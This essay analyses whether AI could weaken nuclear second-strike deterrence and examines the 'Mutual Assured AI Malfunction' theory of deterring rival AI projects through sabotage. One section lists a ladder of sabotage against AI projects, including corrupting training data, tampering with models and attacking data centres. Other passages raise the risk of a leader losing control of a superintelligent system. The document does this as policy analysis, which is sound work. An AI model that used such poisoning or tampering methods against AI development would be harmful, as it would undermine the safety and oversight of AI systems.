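US policy has long assumed otherwise. Supporters of damage limitation, which means targeting an enemy's nuclear forces to weaken its retaliation, see an enormous difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. They also think an adversary who expects the United States to suffer less will take American threats more seriously. Winter-Levy treats the level of damage a country would accept as a political question that nobody can answer in advance.

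How certain a leader must be before striking also depends on what the leader expects to happen otherwise. If disarming a rival brought a gain of 50 and a failed strike a loss of 1,000, a leader would need to be about 95 per cent confident of success. But a leader who believes that the rival is about to launch faces a loss of up to 1,000 even without striking, and might then order a strike with much worse odds. The need for certainty therefore protects better against a surprise attack in peacetime than against a strike in a severe crisis.

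Winter-Levy also cites the period when only the United States had nuclear weapons. American leaders did not attack the Soviet Union, partly because they thought the public would not tolerate an unprovoked nuclear strike. This is encouraging, but it is a single case, and the early American arsenal was small.

### Why the side that hides has the advantage

A retaliator needs a much lower success rate than a state trying to prevent retaliation. In the roundtable on Jervis's book, the political scientist Charles Glaser estimated that a retaliator has to destroy between tens and a few hundred targets to bring down an adversary's society. Nuclear weapons are also cheap enough for a wealthy state to build in large numbers. Each superpower deployed roughly 10,000 strategic warheads during the Cold War.

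If a state has 1,000 warheads and needs 50 to reach their targets, an attacker must stop more than 95 per cent of the arsenal. Doubling the arsenal raises that threshold to 97.5 per cent. The attacker also has to succeed against submarines, trucks, silos and bombers at the same time, because the defender can lose any one of these and still retaliate with the others.

The defender does not need AI as good as the attacker's, because nets over roads, decoys and faster launchers all make its missiles harder to find. Stefanick (2025) expects protection for missile submarines to improve faster than the threats to them. AI can also help the defender hide. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, the RAND researcher Edward Geist believes that AI may become a "fog of war machine" that makes military deception more effective.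 However, Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large enough lead could overcome the defender's advantages.

Some countermeasures are themselves dangerous. A government that fears losing its missiles may let junior officers launch them, or require fewer steps before a counterattack. Winter-Levy and Lalwani worry most about states with fewer resources and less experience managing nuclear weapons, such as India and Pakistan. They expect deterrence to survive, but with more weapons and more accidents.

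### When the US Navy could follow Soviet submarines

The defender's advantage has lapsed before. The US Navy secretly tracked Soviet missile submarines, at times with considerable success, from the 1960s to the 1980s. It could do so partly because Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, to reach the open ocean. American submarines could sail straight out from either coast.

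*Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015), an article by Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green, argues that American intelligence had important successes against submarines and mobile missiles, and that second-strike forces have been far more vulnerable than most analysts believe. Jervis accepted the point about submarines, admitting that the Soviet force he had considered clearly invulnerable was not.

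The Navy could not count on this advantage lasting. According to a book extract quoted in the blog post *Shadowing Soviet subs during the cold war*, the trailing operations could work only while Soviet submarines were noisy, their crews did not know how often the Americans followed them, and the submarines kept patrolling the open sea. The Soviet Union later built quieter submarines and kept many of them in defended waters near home. The Navy pursued them there, or planned to. Ford and Rosenberg (2005) found in *The Naval Intelligence Underpinnings of Reagan's Maritime Strategy* that the strategy explicitly targeted missile submarines to pressure the Kremlin in a crisis or early in a war.

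Winter-Levy says that the United States never came close to being able to disarm the Soviet Union. That is a fair reading, but the episode also shows that a nuclear power can be slow to adapt, especially to a weakness its rival keeps secret.

AI could recreate this problem. A rival would notice if the United States filled an ocean with sensors or built a huge missile defence, but it might not notice if American software became much better at interpreting data the United States already collected. Such a breakthrough would be more useful for a surprise attack than for coercion, because its value would depend on secrecy.

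### If AI improves too quickly

Winter-Levy and Lalwani concede that very rapid AI progress could upset their conclusion. If one state turns better AI into a military advantage faster than its rivals protect their arsenals, a window of vulnerability opens. This could happen if AI went from below human ability to far above it within months, or with slower progress if a government was slow to respond.

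They expect some obstacles to remain even then. An army would have to test new systems, rewrite its plans and retrain its people without alarming a rival into striking first. Leaders also have a clearer picture of nuclear war than of life after another country has won an AI race, which should make them more cautious about a first strike. But the rival's bureaucracy is slow too, and slow institutions protect deterrence only if they delay the attacker more than the defender. Lalwani thinks governments should prepare for very fast progress even if they consider it unlikely.

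### When a state doubts its own deterrent

Long argues in the roundtable that a deterrent can lose some of its value before anyone is able to destroy it, if its owner stops trusting it. The evidence comes from the last decade of the Cold War. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union had more than 7,000 strategic nuclear weapons, but a classified American review later judged the force "highly vulnerable to a US surprise attack". In the 1980s a senior adviser to the Soviet defence ministry estimated that the country's land-based missile forces could hit 80 targets in retaliation, against a requirement of 200.

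The Soviet leader Yuri Andropov ordered a large intelligence effort to detect preparations for an American attack. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the general staff, despaired of matching American weapons. "Modern military power is based on technology, and technology is based on computers," he said, but the Soviet defence ministry did not have a computer in every office. A Chinese general who expected to fall behind in AI could reason similarly.

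Moscow responded to these doubts by deploying Perimeter and exploring a nuclear-armed torpedo that could cross an ocean beneath any missile shield, rather than by making immediate concessions. Podvig (2008) describes in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* how fear of Soviet missiles had similarly led to a massive American build-up a few years earlier, although he does not think the feared weakness existed. A state that doubts its own resolve might also automate more of its response. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that AI could make nuclear threats more effective.

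Over a longer period, Soviet doubts may have weakened Moscow's bargaining position. Long believes that the prospect of losing the competition pushed Mikhail Gorbachev towards risky domestic reforms. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) finds that Washington's idea of strategic stability prevailed over Moscow's in the START I treaty of 1991. But the Soviet economy was failing by then, so nobody can say how much Soviet fears about second-strike capability contributed to these outcomes.

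In the earlier example, suppose Russia came to believe that AI had reduced the harm a nuclear war would do to the United States from 1,000 to 200. Washington could then tolerate a risk of about 5 per cent instead of 1. Russia would still outlast the United States in a dispute over an interest it valued at 100, for which it would run a 10 per cent risk. But for an interest it valued at 30, Russia's limit would be 3 per cent, so it would back down first. A country with a lead in AI could therefore win disputes of middling importance while its rival's vital interests remained safe.

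Some American officials held similar views. Henry Kissinger doubted in 1969 that a president's resolve in a crisis would be "unaffected by the magnitude of Soviet retaliatory capability". Jervis suggested that the Reagan administration may have provoked the Soviet military partly because it expected American nuclear superiority to discourage a dangerous response. But Reagan and his colleagues said at the time that the United States was behind, and Jervis thought historians would need more declassified documents to find out whether this explanation was right.

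## The view that a large lead in AI could break nuclear deterrence

Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect deterrence to survive because an attacker would have to eliminate every weapon at once. Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, accepts that this is nearly impossible today, but he thinks the obstacle is expense rather than physical limits. In June 2026 he argued that AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s for the country that leads in AI, making a disarming strike a realistic option.

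Pimpale assumes AI agents that can do most programming, engineering design and office work around the clock while people still run the experiments, so the argument does not require superintelligence. In *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, owencb (2024) had already warned that automated research would speed up military technology and disrupt the conditions that keep the peace. Pimpale adds an account of what the leading state would build and what it would cost.

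### Six requirements for a disarming strike

An attacker would have to meet six requirements at the same time, according to Pimpale:

- Suppress launch on warning, the practice of firing missiles when sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed. The attacker needs weapons that arrive within minutes, or some way to disrupt the warning.
- Locate and destroy the rival's missile submarines, all within minutes of one another.
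- Locate and destroy its mobile launchers, if it has any.
- Destroy all its silos. Their positions are known, but each needs almost a direct hit.
- Defend against the missiles that survive. The better the defence, the more the first strike can afford to miss.
- Overcome the nuclear taboo. In the past, fallout from even a perfect strike would have killed tens of millions of people. Pimpale thinks that missiles accurate to within a few metres could use much smaller warheads and reduce the deaths to tens of thousands.

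Expense does little to explain the last of these, because a president who could afford the strike and believed the lower estimate of deaths might still refuse to order it.

The fifth requirement, missile defence, matters most because every other step will let some weapons through. In the essay *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale writes that missile defence "is what makes the whole scheme viable". The United States has only 44 interceptors that can stop long-range missiles, and each has a 55 per cent chance of hitting a warhead. Firing four at each warhead would stop about 96 per cent of them, but the interceptors would run out after eleven warheads, and a single surviving submarine could carry many more than that.

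### What an interceptor costs

Pimpale's main argument is that AI could shift the cost-exchange ratio in favour of missile defence. Suppose a nuclear missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. A state that relies on missile defence must then spend $10 for every $1 its rival spends on missiles, so the rival can always overwhelm it. If AI lowers the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival, which lacks the AI, still pays $1 million per missile, the defender spends only 10 cents for every $1 the rival spends, and the rival can no longer keep up.

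In this example the interceptor becomes a hundred times cheaper, but Pimpale forecasts only a tenfold saving, which would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile. The leading state would still need several interceptors for each warhead, and many missiles carry several warheads, so missiles would cost less than the interceptors needed to stop them.

His estimates for real systems show the same problem. An American ground-based interceptor cost about $70 million in 2011, and Pimpale thinks AI could reduce this to about $3 million. But he thinks a company like SpaceX could build it for a quarter of the price without AI, so AI would account for a sixfold saving. Each interceptor sits in a silo that costs about $21 million, mostly for manual labour and materials that AI would not make much cheaper. With the silo included, the price falls from $91 million to $24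 million, which is less than a fourfold saving. Pimpale suggests grouping interceptors to spread the cost of the silos.

Pimpale estimates that 100,000 interceptors in orbit, which need no silos, would cost about $20 billion, half for the interceptors and half for launching them. The launch estimate assumes that SpaceX's Starship rocket cuts the price of reaching orbit from about $1,600 a kilogram to $100, a reduction that would have little to do with AI. The interceptor estimate starts from a 1988 figure, worth roughly $0.9 million to $1.5 million each in today's money, and assumes that AI and mass production reduce it to $100,000. If only launch prices fell, the constellation would cost between $100 billion and $160 billion.

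The second saving is probably the more important one, because analysts say that interceptors, not launch, drive the cost of Golden Dome, the missile shield that President Trump wants to build (Albon, 2025, *Golden Dome costs driven by interceptors, not launch, analysts say*). Golden Dome's troubles also support Pimpale's premise that expense has been the obstacle. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in May 2026 that the shield could cost as much as $1.2 trillion over 20 years, and senators whose support Trump needs doubt that it would work (Novelly, 2026, *Senators question Golden Dome feasibility*). The general in charge had warned in August that there would be no Golden Dome unless Congress made funding it a priority (Novelly, 2026, *‘There is no Golden Dome’ unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns*).

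A shield in orbit would keep its main weakness even if interceptors were cheap, because they circle the Earth and only the few near a launch can stop the missile. Pimpale uses a figure of 10,000 interceptors in orbit to stop one missile, and 100,000 to stop ten fired in quick succession from the same place. Even at his low prices, each missile that the rival added to such a salvo would cost the leading state another $2 billion. He accepts that the shield could not stop a full arsenal, and wants it only for the few dozen missiles that might survive a first strike. His cost-exchange argument therefore works only if the first strike has already destroyed most of the rival's weapons.

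### Whether AI could cut costs tenfold

Pimpale supports his forecast with the financial accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of their spending. Administration, which includes finance, legal work and sales, takes 21 to 22 per cent. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent is "cost of revenues", the cost of building and launching rockets.

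If AI did all the research and administration for free, 31 to 51 per cent of the cost would remain, making a rocket two to three times cheaper. This overstates the saving, because research budgets also pay for propellant, test sites and hardware. For a tenfold saving, production would also have to become three to five times cheaper.

Pimpale expects production costs to fall partly because they include the pay of manufacturing, quality and test engineers, whose work AI might also do. Components could become cheaper too. A star tracker, the device a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000, though its camera sensor, housing and processor may cost only a few thousand dollars. Most of the difference covers research and testing, whose cost the manufacturer must recover from few sales. Pimpale expects even bigger savings on weapons, because defence companies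 do more paperwork and pay more for staff with security clearances, while an AI model would need clearance only once.

The star tracker shows that some parts could become more than ten times cheaper, but AI may not be necessary. A government that ordered 100,000 of them would spread the cost of research over so many units that the price would fall steeply even without AI, and a lagging state with large factories could do the same. For the whole system to become ten times cheaper, manual labour and raw materials would have to make up less than a tenth of its present cost. Pimpale says his forecast does not depend on better robots, but he does not show that manual work makes up so small a share of the cost.

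### How long the lead would have to last

Pimpale considers production the largest technical uncertainty. AI may be good at designing a cheap interceptor, but building hundreds of thousands of them to a consistent standard depends on know-how that factory staff rarely write down, so developers have little to train a model on. Experiments also take time, and an AI that thinks faster cannot speed up a project that is waiting for test results. He estimates that a state would need two to five years to turn a sufficient lead in AI into the ability to strike.

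Pimpale puts the current American lead over China at about seven months. If the gap stayed that small, China could use equally good AI to cut the cost of its own missiles and decoys long before the United States finished building its interceptors. He expects the gap to grow, because governments will guard AI secrets more closely and better AI will speed up AI research, but he is very unsure which country will end up ahead.

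The argument is stronger when applied to Russia, which has almost no AI industry. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, argues that the United States probably could not disarm China, because China would use its own AI to keep improving its deterrent. It ranks Russia as more vulnerable and the smaller nuclear powers as the most vulnerable. On this view, nuclear weapons give only temporary protection to a state that cannot develop or use advanced AI.

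Pimpale's plan would also be hard to keep secret. The strike he considers most feasible would come without warning in peacetime, when most submarines are in port and mobile launchers are in their garrisons. But nobody could put 100,000 interceptors into orbit unnoticed. A rival that saw them go up would send out its submarines and launchers, and the attacker would lose the advantage of surprise. Pimpale replies that the leading state could defeat each countermeasure faster than the lagging state could produce the next. This is plausible for software, but some countermeasures are simple. He himself estimates that Russia or China could put metal nets over patrol roads within months.

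### A century of research in ten years

Pimpale is mostly concerned with making known technologies cheaper, but AI might also produce new ones. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes a scenario in which AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. By 2040, navies would have sensors they would otherwise have expected in about 2130. The last of the US Navy's twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines would not yet have made its first deployment, but navies would already have sensors fifty years ahead of those its planners expected at the end of its service.

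This is a thought experiment, not a forecast. Pruet and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have few measurements of AI's effect on science and "no sound ability to project into the future". They contrast two opinions that national leaders hear. Microsoft's chief executive wants to compress the next 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials science into 25. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan warn that AI could slow science down, because a tool that makes good predictions from a wrong theory may keep researchers attached to that theory.

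The example also leaves out research on hiding submarines. AI might improve methods of making them quieter as quickly as it improves sensors. But a navy can refit an old submarine only to a limited extent, while an adversary can immediately use new software to search for it. Faster science therefore favours the side that can replace its equipment sooner, and missile submarines are among the slowest weapons to replace.

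### Two other assessments

Paul Bracken, an emeritus professor at Yale, thinks the change has already begun. In *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, Bracken (2026) writes that AI, together with drones, hacked phones and sensors in space, can now track and destroy moving targets that armed forces could not reliably follow until recently. He compares this to the phone apps American car insurers use to monitor customers, which record speed, acceleration and turns. From these records, an insurer can learn a household's habits well enough to tell whether a parent or a teenager is driving. The comparison makes tracking look easier than it is, because drivers install the app voluntarily to get a discount, while missile crews try to avoid being followed.

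Unlike Pimpale, Bracken expects no state to stay ahead for long, because rivals will copy each advance or find a way around it. He still thinks the next 15 years will be more dangerous, "perhaps unacceptably so", because AI will spread into nuclear forces whatever any one government does. If he is right, no state will gain a lasting ability to disarm another, but governments will repeatedly have to wonder whether a rival can disarm them.

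In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) are unsure whether even very advanced AI could disarm a nuclear power. They were responding to former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who predicted that superintelligence would locate an enemy's nuclear weapons and disable them with billions of tiny drones. Goldstein and Salib point out that nuclear warheads are a 1940s technology, that nobody can directly hack an offline weapon, and that physics limits how much of a submarine's noise can travel through churning seawater. They think the most common mistake about AI is to underrate it, and the second most common is to assume it can do anything. Their point about hacking barely weakens Pimpale's argument, which relies mainly on satellites and interceptors, but the physical limits would affect his plan too.

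### What a lagging state could do

A state that fears losing its deterrent can build more weapons. Bracken expected this response in *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), a study for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, because a larger force offsets better tracking. Fetter and Sankaran also warn in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (2024) that constant surveillance of mobile weapons could set off an arms race. China is already expanding its arsenal, whatever the reason. The Pentagon estimates that it grew from just over 200 warheads in 2020 to about 600 in 2025 and could reach 1,000 by 2030.

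Pimpale thinks a build-up would work at first, because the attacker would need more weapons to match every new silo. Earlier arms races ended in treaties when both sides found them too expensive. In this one, the leading state's costs would keep falling, so it would have less reason to stop.

Pimpale reads recent Russian and Chinese statements as moves towards launch on warning, which is a quicker response. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and either country, but one fired from a submarine near the coast could arrive in under ten. In that time, officers must detect the attack and inform their leaders, who must decide how to respond and get an order to the missile crews. Around 1980, Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, received a call at night reporting that hundreds of missiles were on their way. He was about a minute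 from telephoning Carter when he learned in a second call that it was a false alarm.

Governments might also loosen their control over launches, which Winter-Levy and Lalwani fear would lead to accidents. Goldstein and Salib think more governments could build successors to the Soviet Dead Hand, and that these might fire automatically unless someone regularly sent a coded signal. In *The Relationship between Nuclear Weapons and the New War Machines*, an article on Defense.info, Bracken expects North Korea to scatter its mobile launchers in a severe crisis, unlock its warheads and perhaps authorise commanders in advance to fire. He thinks it would do this more because it feared that AI-guided conventional weapons could destroy its missiles than because it feared American nuclear weapons.

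A desperate state could get around missile defences by smuggling a bomb into the enemy's country, or by threatening to detonate a large stockpile on its own soil and cause a nuclear winter. The second threat is hard to believe because the state would kill its own people first.

Pimpale thinks the lagging state would do better to disrupt its rival's AI development while the gap is still small. Once the leading state has used its AI to build the satellites and interceptors, attacking its data centres would achieve little.

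The last option is a treaty that limits satellites, interceptors or the compute used for weapons research. The leading state has little reason to sign one, because its position improves while it waits. If it expects to be much stronger in five years, it will demand terms that reflect its future strength. Pimpale imagines the lagging state offering minerals, market access or its claims in space. Such a deal would seem wildly unequal at the time.

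The lagging state would also need assurance that its rival would keep to the deal. Pimpale suggests that the leading state place missile designs or an AI model in escrow as collateral, which the lagging state would receive if its rival cheated. This could work while the two are fairly close. But a government strong enough to break the treaty without fear may also be strong enough to block the release of the collateral.

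### Danger before anyone can strike

Most of these responses would begin long before a disarming strike was possible. Submarines take years to build and serve for decades, so a government that orders one now has to guess what sensors will be able to find in 2060. Pimpale expects that even if the major powers only believe that AI may weaken their deterrents, they will have reason to expand their arsenals, shorten the time for decisions and target one another's satellites and chip industries.

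A government can rationally take precautions against a disarming strike even if AI never makes one possible. Suppose it sees a 10 per cent chance that a rival will become able to disarm it, and counts losing its deterrent as a loss of 500. Its expected loss is 50. Suppose also that launch on warning would remove this danger but add a 2 per cent chance of an accidental nuclear war, which the government counts as a loss of 1,000. The expected loss from the precaution is 20, so the government should adopt it. Its rival now faces the same 2 per cent risk without having agreed to it, and may respond with precautions of its own.

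China has already reacted strongly to a capability that a US system may not have had. It protested fiercely when the United States deployed THAAD, a missile-defence system, in South Korea to guard against North Korean missiles. Pimpale attributes the protest to a fear that THAAD might be able to tell real Chinese warheads from decoys.

Such fears could also lead to a preventive attack on the leader's AI programme. In a simple model by Pruet and colleagues, a state that can never catch up does better by waiting if AI improves gradually, but may do better by attacking if AI could suddenly give the leader a decisive strategic advantage. A government that believes it has time to respond is therefore less likely to attack. Rivals will find it hard to reassure each other that they have time, because work inside a data centre may be almost impossible to observe from outside. The lagging state would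 have to estimate how close its rival was to a breakthrough, and its military planners would have good reason to assume that one was near.

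## The view that rivals will deter each other by threatening sabotage

A state that is falling behind in AI might do best to disrupt its rival's programme early, while an attack could still make a difference. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases a theory of deterrence on that possibility. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that no great power would let another build superintelligence alone, and that a government that expects sabotage will not try to do so. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction.

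### Why a rival would not wait

The argument starts from what a lagging state would face if it did nothing. The leader might fully automate AI research, a process that Hendrycks and his co-authors call an intelligence recursion. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working about 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, the leader would make a decade of advances in a year.

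A leader that kept control of the resulting system might gain a "strategic monopoly", meaning weapons and defences that cancel its rivals' nuclear deterrents. If it lost control, the system would endanger every country, including the leader's allies. The lagging state would do badly in both cases, so the leader's promises of good intentions would not reassure it.

States have considered preventive attacks for weaker reasons. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. But the United States attacked neither country, and both built nuclear weapons. These cases show that governments consider such attacks but may decide to live with a frightening rival instead.

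### From espionage to missiles

A state that wanted to stop a rival's project could choose from a ladder of actions, which Hendrycks and colleagues set out in rising order of severity:

1. Spies read the developers' workplace messages and break into their phones to learn what the project is doing.
2. Hackers or blackmailed insiders covertly corrupt training data, tamper with the model or make chips fail more often, so that the finished system performs poorly.
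3. Open cyberattacks delete code or disable the cooling and power supply of a data centre.
4. Missiles or other physical attacks destroy data centres or the power plants that serve them.
5. The attacker widens the conflict by hitting many data centres at once or threatening targets unrelated to AI.

They think the fourth step is probably unnecessary, because there are so many ways to interfere with the training of a large model. They also think a leader could not easily protect itself. No current defence can shield an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. An underground one would take three to five times as long to build and could cost several hundred billion dollars, and a rival could sabotage it during construction.

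Left alone, this situation could easily lead to war, so "Superintelligence Strategy" proposes several measures to make it safer. It recommends that governments tell each other in advance how they would respond to particular acts, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a larger war. They should also prepare better cyberattacks to avoid using missiles, build large data centres far from cities, and agree not to fortify them. The agreement not to fortify is modelled on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences. The paper also recommends that governments let rivals inspect AI projects, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs a consumer chatbot.

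Hendrycks and his co-authors hope the standoff would postpone superintelligence until the great powers could build it together, slowly and under joint supervision, accepting very little risk of losing control. They do not expect the standoff to last for decades.

### A forecast and a recommendation

The theory is both a forecast that states will behave this way and a recommendation that they should. Someone could accept the forecast and still consider MAIM a disaster, or like the idea but doubt that any government would carry out the threat.

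Hendrycks and colleagues recommend preparing attacks, though they say they don't advocate carrying them out and compare themselves to Cold War analysts who described mutual assured destruction without wanting a nuclear war. They suggest measuring the strength of the deterrent by the number of critical, undisclosed software flaws that could cripple a major AI project. A government that keeps such flaws secret for this purpose also leaves them open to criminals and other spies.

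They have been less consistent about the forecast. In the paper's abstract they wrote that MAIM "already describes the strategic picture", but in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* they wrote that "we may soon enter" it. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics that September, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) described the default as "unstructured preemption", which their measures would turn into something more stable. This forecast is weaker than the original and more believable. States may well have the motive and the means for sabotage, but deterrence does not follow automatically.

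There is little sign so far that either superpower fears imminent defeat in AI. Michael Mazarr of RAND reports in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, and that most Chinese experts expect a gradual contest in which applying AI matters as much as having the best model. Karl Mueller, also of RAND, points out in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that Beijing might prefer to let the Americans reach AGI first, steal the research and put it to better use. In that case, Beijing would want American laboratories to keep working.

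Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies and military hackers don't need great strategic insight, since their job is already to spy on rivals and prepare to disrupt their technology. This is a convincing reason to expect spying and cyber sabotage, but it gives much less reason to expect a government to fire missiles at a nuclear power.

### When attacking looks better than waiting

A simple inequality shows what the lagging state has to weigh. It should attack if:

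chance that sabotage works × chance that the rival's lead becomes decisive × loss if it does > cost of attacking

The following numbers are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose a state would lose 1 if its rival gained a decisive lead and 0.2 by attacking, including the risk of retaliation, and sabotage has a 0.5 chance of working. If the rival's lead has a 0.1 chance of becoming decisive, an attack prevents an expected loss of 0.05. This is less than 0.2, so the state waits. If the lead has a 0.7 chance of becoming decisive, an attack prevents an expected loss of 0.35, so the state attacks. It attacks whenever that chance is above 0.4.

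These two results correspond to the gradual case in the model by Pruet and colleagues, where the chance of a decisive lead is low, and the abrupt case, where it is high. The lagging government's choice depends on which case it believes it is in. Two governments with the same intelligence reports could make opposite choices because they hold different theories of how AI develops.

Pruet and colleagues add an intermediate case, "spiky AI", which is extraordinary in a few areas and ordinary elsewhere. Their example is cybersecurity, since cyberattacks are the main tool of sabotage. Superb cyber defences could reduce the chance of successfully sabotaging the leader from 0.5 to 0.2. The lagging state would then wait even in the abrupt case, since 0.2 × 0.7 is only 0.14. But if it saw those defences coming, it would have a reason to attack before they were ready.

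The cost of attacking also varies greatly along the ladder. Suppose a covert cyberattack costs only 0.01 and has a 0.2 chance of working. In the gradual case it prevents an expected loss of 0.02, so it is worth trying. Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, likewise argues that an attack that costs almost nothing is tempting even when it will probably fail. The likely result is constant low-level sabotage however fast AI advances, with missiles a serious option only if a government expects a sudden jump.

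### Whether the threat would stop the leader

Even if sabotage makes sense for the lagging state, the threat of it may not deter the leader. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that a state loses about as much by stopping its AI programme as by having a rival destroy it. Suppose the leader values a decisive lead at 1 and having no programme at 0. Stopping is worth 0, while racing with a 50 per cent chance of being sabotaged is worth 0.5 on average. The leader should therefore keep racing unless sabotage would do harm beyond destroying the programme.

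Hendrycks and Khoja answer that rivals need not demand a complete stop. They could threaten to sabotage only the riskiest methods, especially an intelligence recursion, and leave ordinary AI development alone. The threat would also force a determined leader to spend money on protection. If the leader refused every request for talks or transparency, its rivals would learn something about its intentions.

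The first part of this answer works in the example. If the leader can keep a slower programme worth 0.6, it should prefer that to a race worth 0.5. But it must believe that its rivals will leave the slower programme alone. If they will sabotage its programme whether or not it slows down, the leader gains nothing by holding back. The cheap covert attacks described above therefore weaken the deterrent, because they damage cautious programmes as well as reckless ones.

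Another drawback of covert sabotage is that a government cannot both hide an attack and use it as a warning. Hendrycks and colleagues like covert sabotage because training runs are unpredictable, so the victim may not realise that anyone interfered. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that MAIM works without attribution, since a developer can fear sabotage without knowing who would do it. That is true of the general fear, but they also want to use early, limited attacks to tell a rival that it has crossed a line, and an attack that looks like a software bug cannot do that.

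### Seeing what a rival is doing

Rivals can threaten only the dangerous projects if they can tell which ones are dangerous. Jason Ross Arnold doubts that they can, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). He gives four reasons:

- Chips, compute and data centres are the easiest things to count, but progress also comes from better algorithms and more efficient use of data. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that had cost far less than its American rivals.
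- A breakthrough could come faster than an intelligence agency can collect evidence and persuade its leaders to act.
- Many laboratories at many sites are working on advanced AI, and spies would have to watch them all.
- Spying for reassurance looks the same as spying to steal the technology, so the monitoring may itself provoke a confrontation.

Bad information can cause two kinds of error. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for an attempt to build superintelligence, and recommend sabotage. Or they might learn of a new model design too late. Arnold fears that each side, knowing the other faces the same uncertainty, would feel pressure to attack first.

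Somewhat better intelligence could lead to more mistaken attacks. Suppose there are 1,000 suspicious projects, of which 50 would give their owner a decisive lead. An agency raises the alarm over 45 of those 50, and also over 95 of the 950 harmless ones. About 32 per cent of its alarms are then correct, which is below the 40 per cent at which the lagging state would attack, so the state waits. If the agency halves its false alarms, about 49 per cent of its alarms are correct. The state now attacks, and about half of its attacks hit harmless projects. Mistaken attacks would become rare only if the intelligence were much better.

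Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility is dangerous but say it would be dangerous in any race for superintelligence. They add that most projections put the time from a recursion to superintelligence at months or years, not the days or weeks feared by David Abecassis, one of their critics. They also argue that the threat of sabotage gives states a reason to accept inspections. Inspections could work only if outsiders can check a data centre without learning its secrets, which Hendrycks and colleagues say is possible.

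MAIM did not create the problem, but a threat to attack whatever looks dangerous also gives a developer a reason to conceal its work. Inspections would appeal most to a state that has nothing to hide and trusts the inspectors not to pass on a list of targets.

### Where to draw the line

Even a well-informed government would need to decide how much AI progress to tolerate from a rival. Critics argue that AI development has no clear-cut event like a missile launch. The country in the lead can add chips and automate research in small steps, none of which seems worth a war.

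Hendrycks and Khoja propose full automation of AI research as the red line, but they argue that deterrence doesn't require a precise one. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, without saying how destructive, and nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. Laws that require "reasonable" conduct are also vague, and they still affect what people do.

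The power-grid example is weaker than it looks, because a rival gains little from blacking out American cities in peacetime and a vague threat may be enough to stop it. AI developers make money from every improvement and are already moving towards the line, so persuading them to halt at a point that nobody has defined is harder. Full automation is also hard to recognise from outside, because a laboratory can hand over research to machines one task at a time and keep a few people to approve the results.

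### If sabotage fails or escalates

MAIM is least dangerous while cheap, covert forms of sabotage work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), who favour deterrence over racing, warn in *Against racing to AGI* that these may stop working, because AI could improve surveillance enough to catch saboteurs and developers could harden their systems against hackers. Deterrence would then depend on missile threats alone, which the paper calls "a dangerously unstable situation". Without milder options, a worried government would have to choose between accepting its rival's progress and starting a war.

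Missile strikes might not work either. Mazarr argues that neither superpower could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and his co-authors would say that an attacker needs to disable only the few projects that pose a threat. But in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy argues that even a single Chinese strike on a data centre in Texas might look like the start of a nuclear attack, because China seems to have no missile with enough range that American radar operators could recognise as conventional.

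Mazarr points out that sabotage could also come too late, because a state that had already reached superintelligence could block it. This gives the leader a reason to speed up and the lagging state a reason to attack before it is sure. The leader might itself attack first to protect its position, a possibility that Mueller raises in the book by Kreps and colleagues. Most discussion of MAIM assumes that only the lagging state would attack first.

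### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

Rehman and colleagues at RAND think that the name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) draws a false parallel with the Cold War. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither superpower could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first and each knowing that the other is. They expected each side to watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, producing "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

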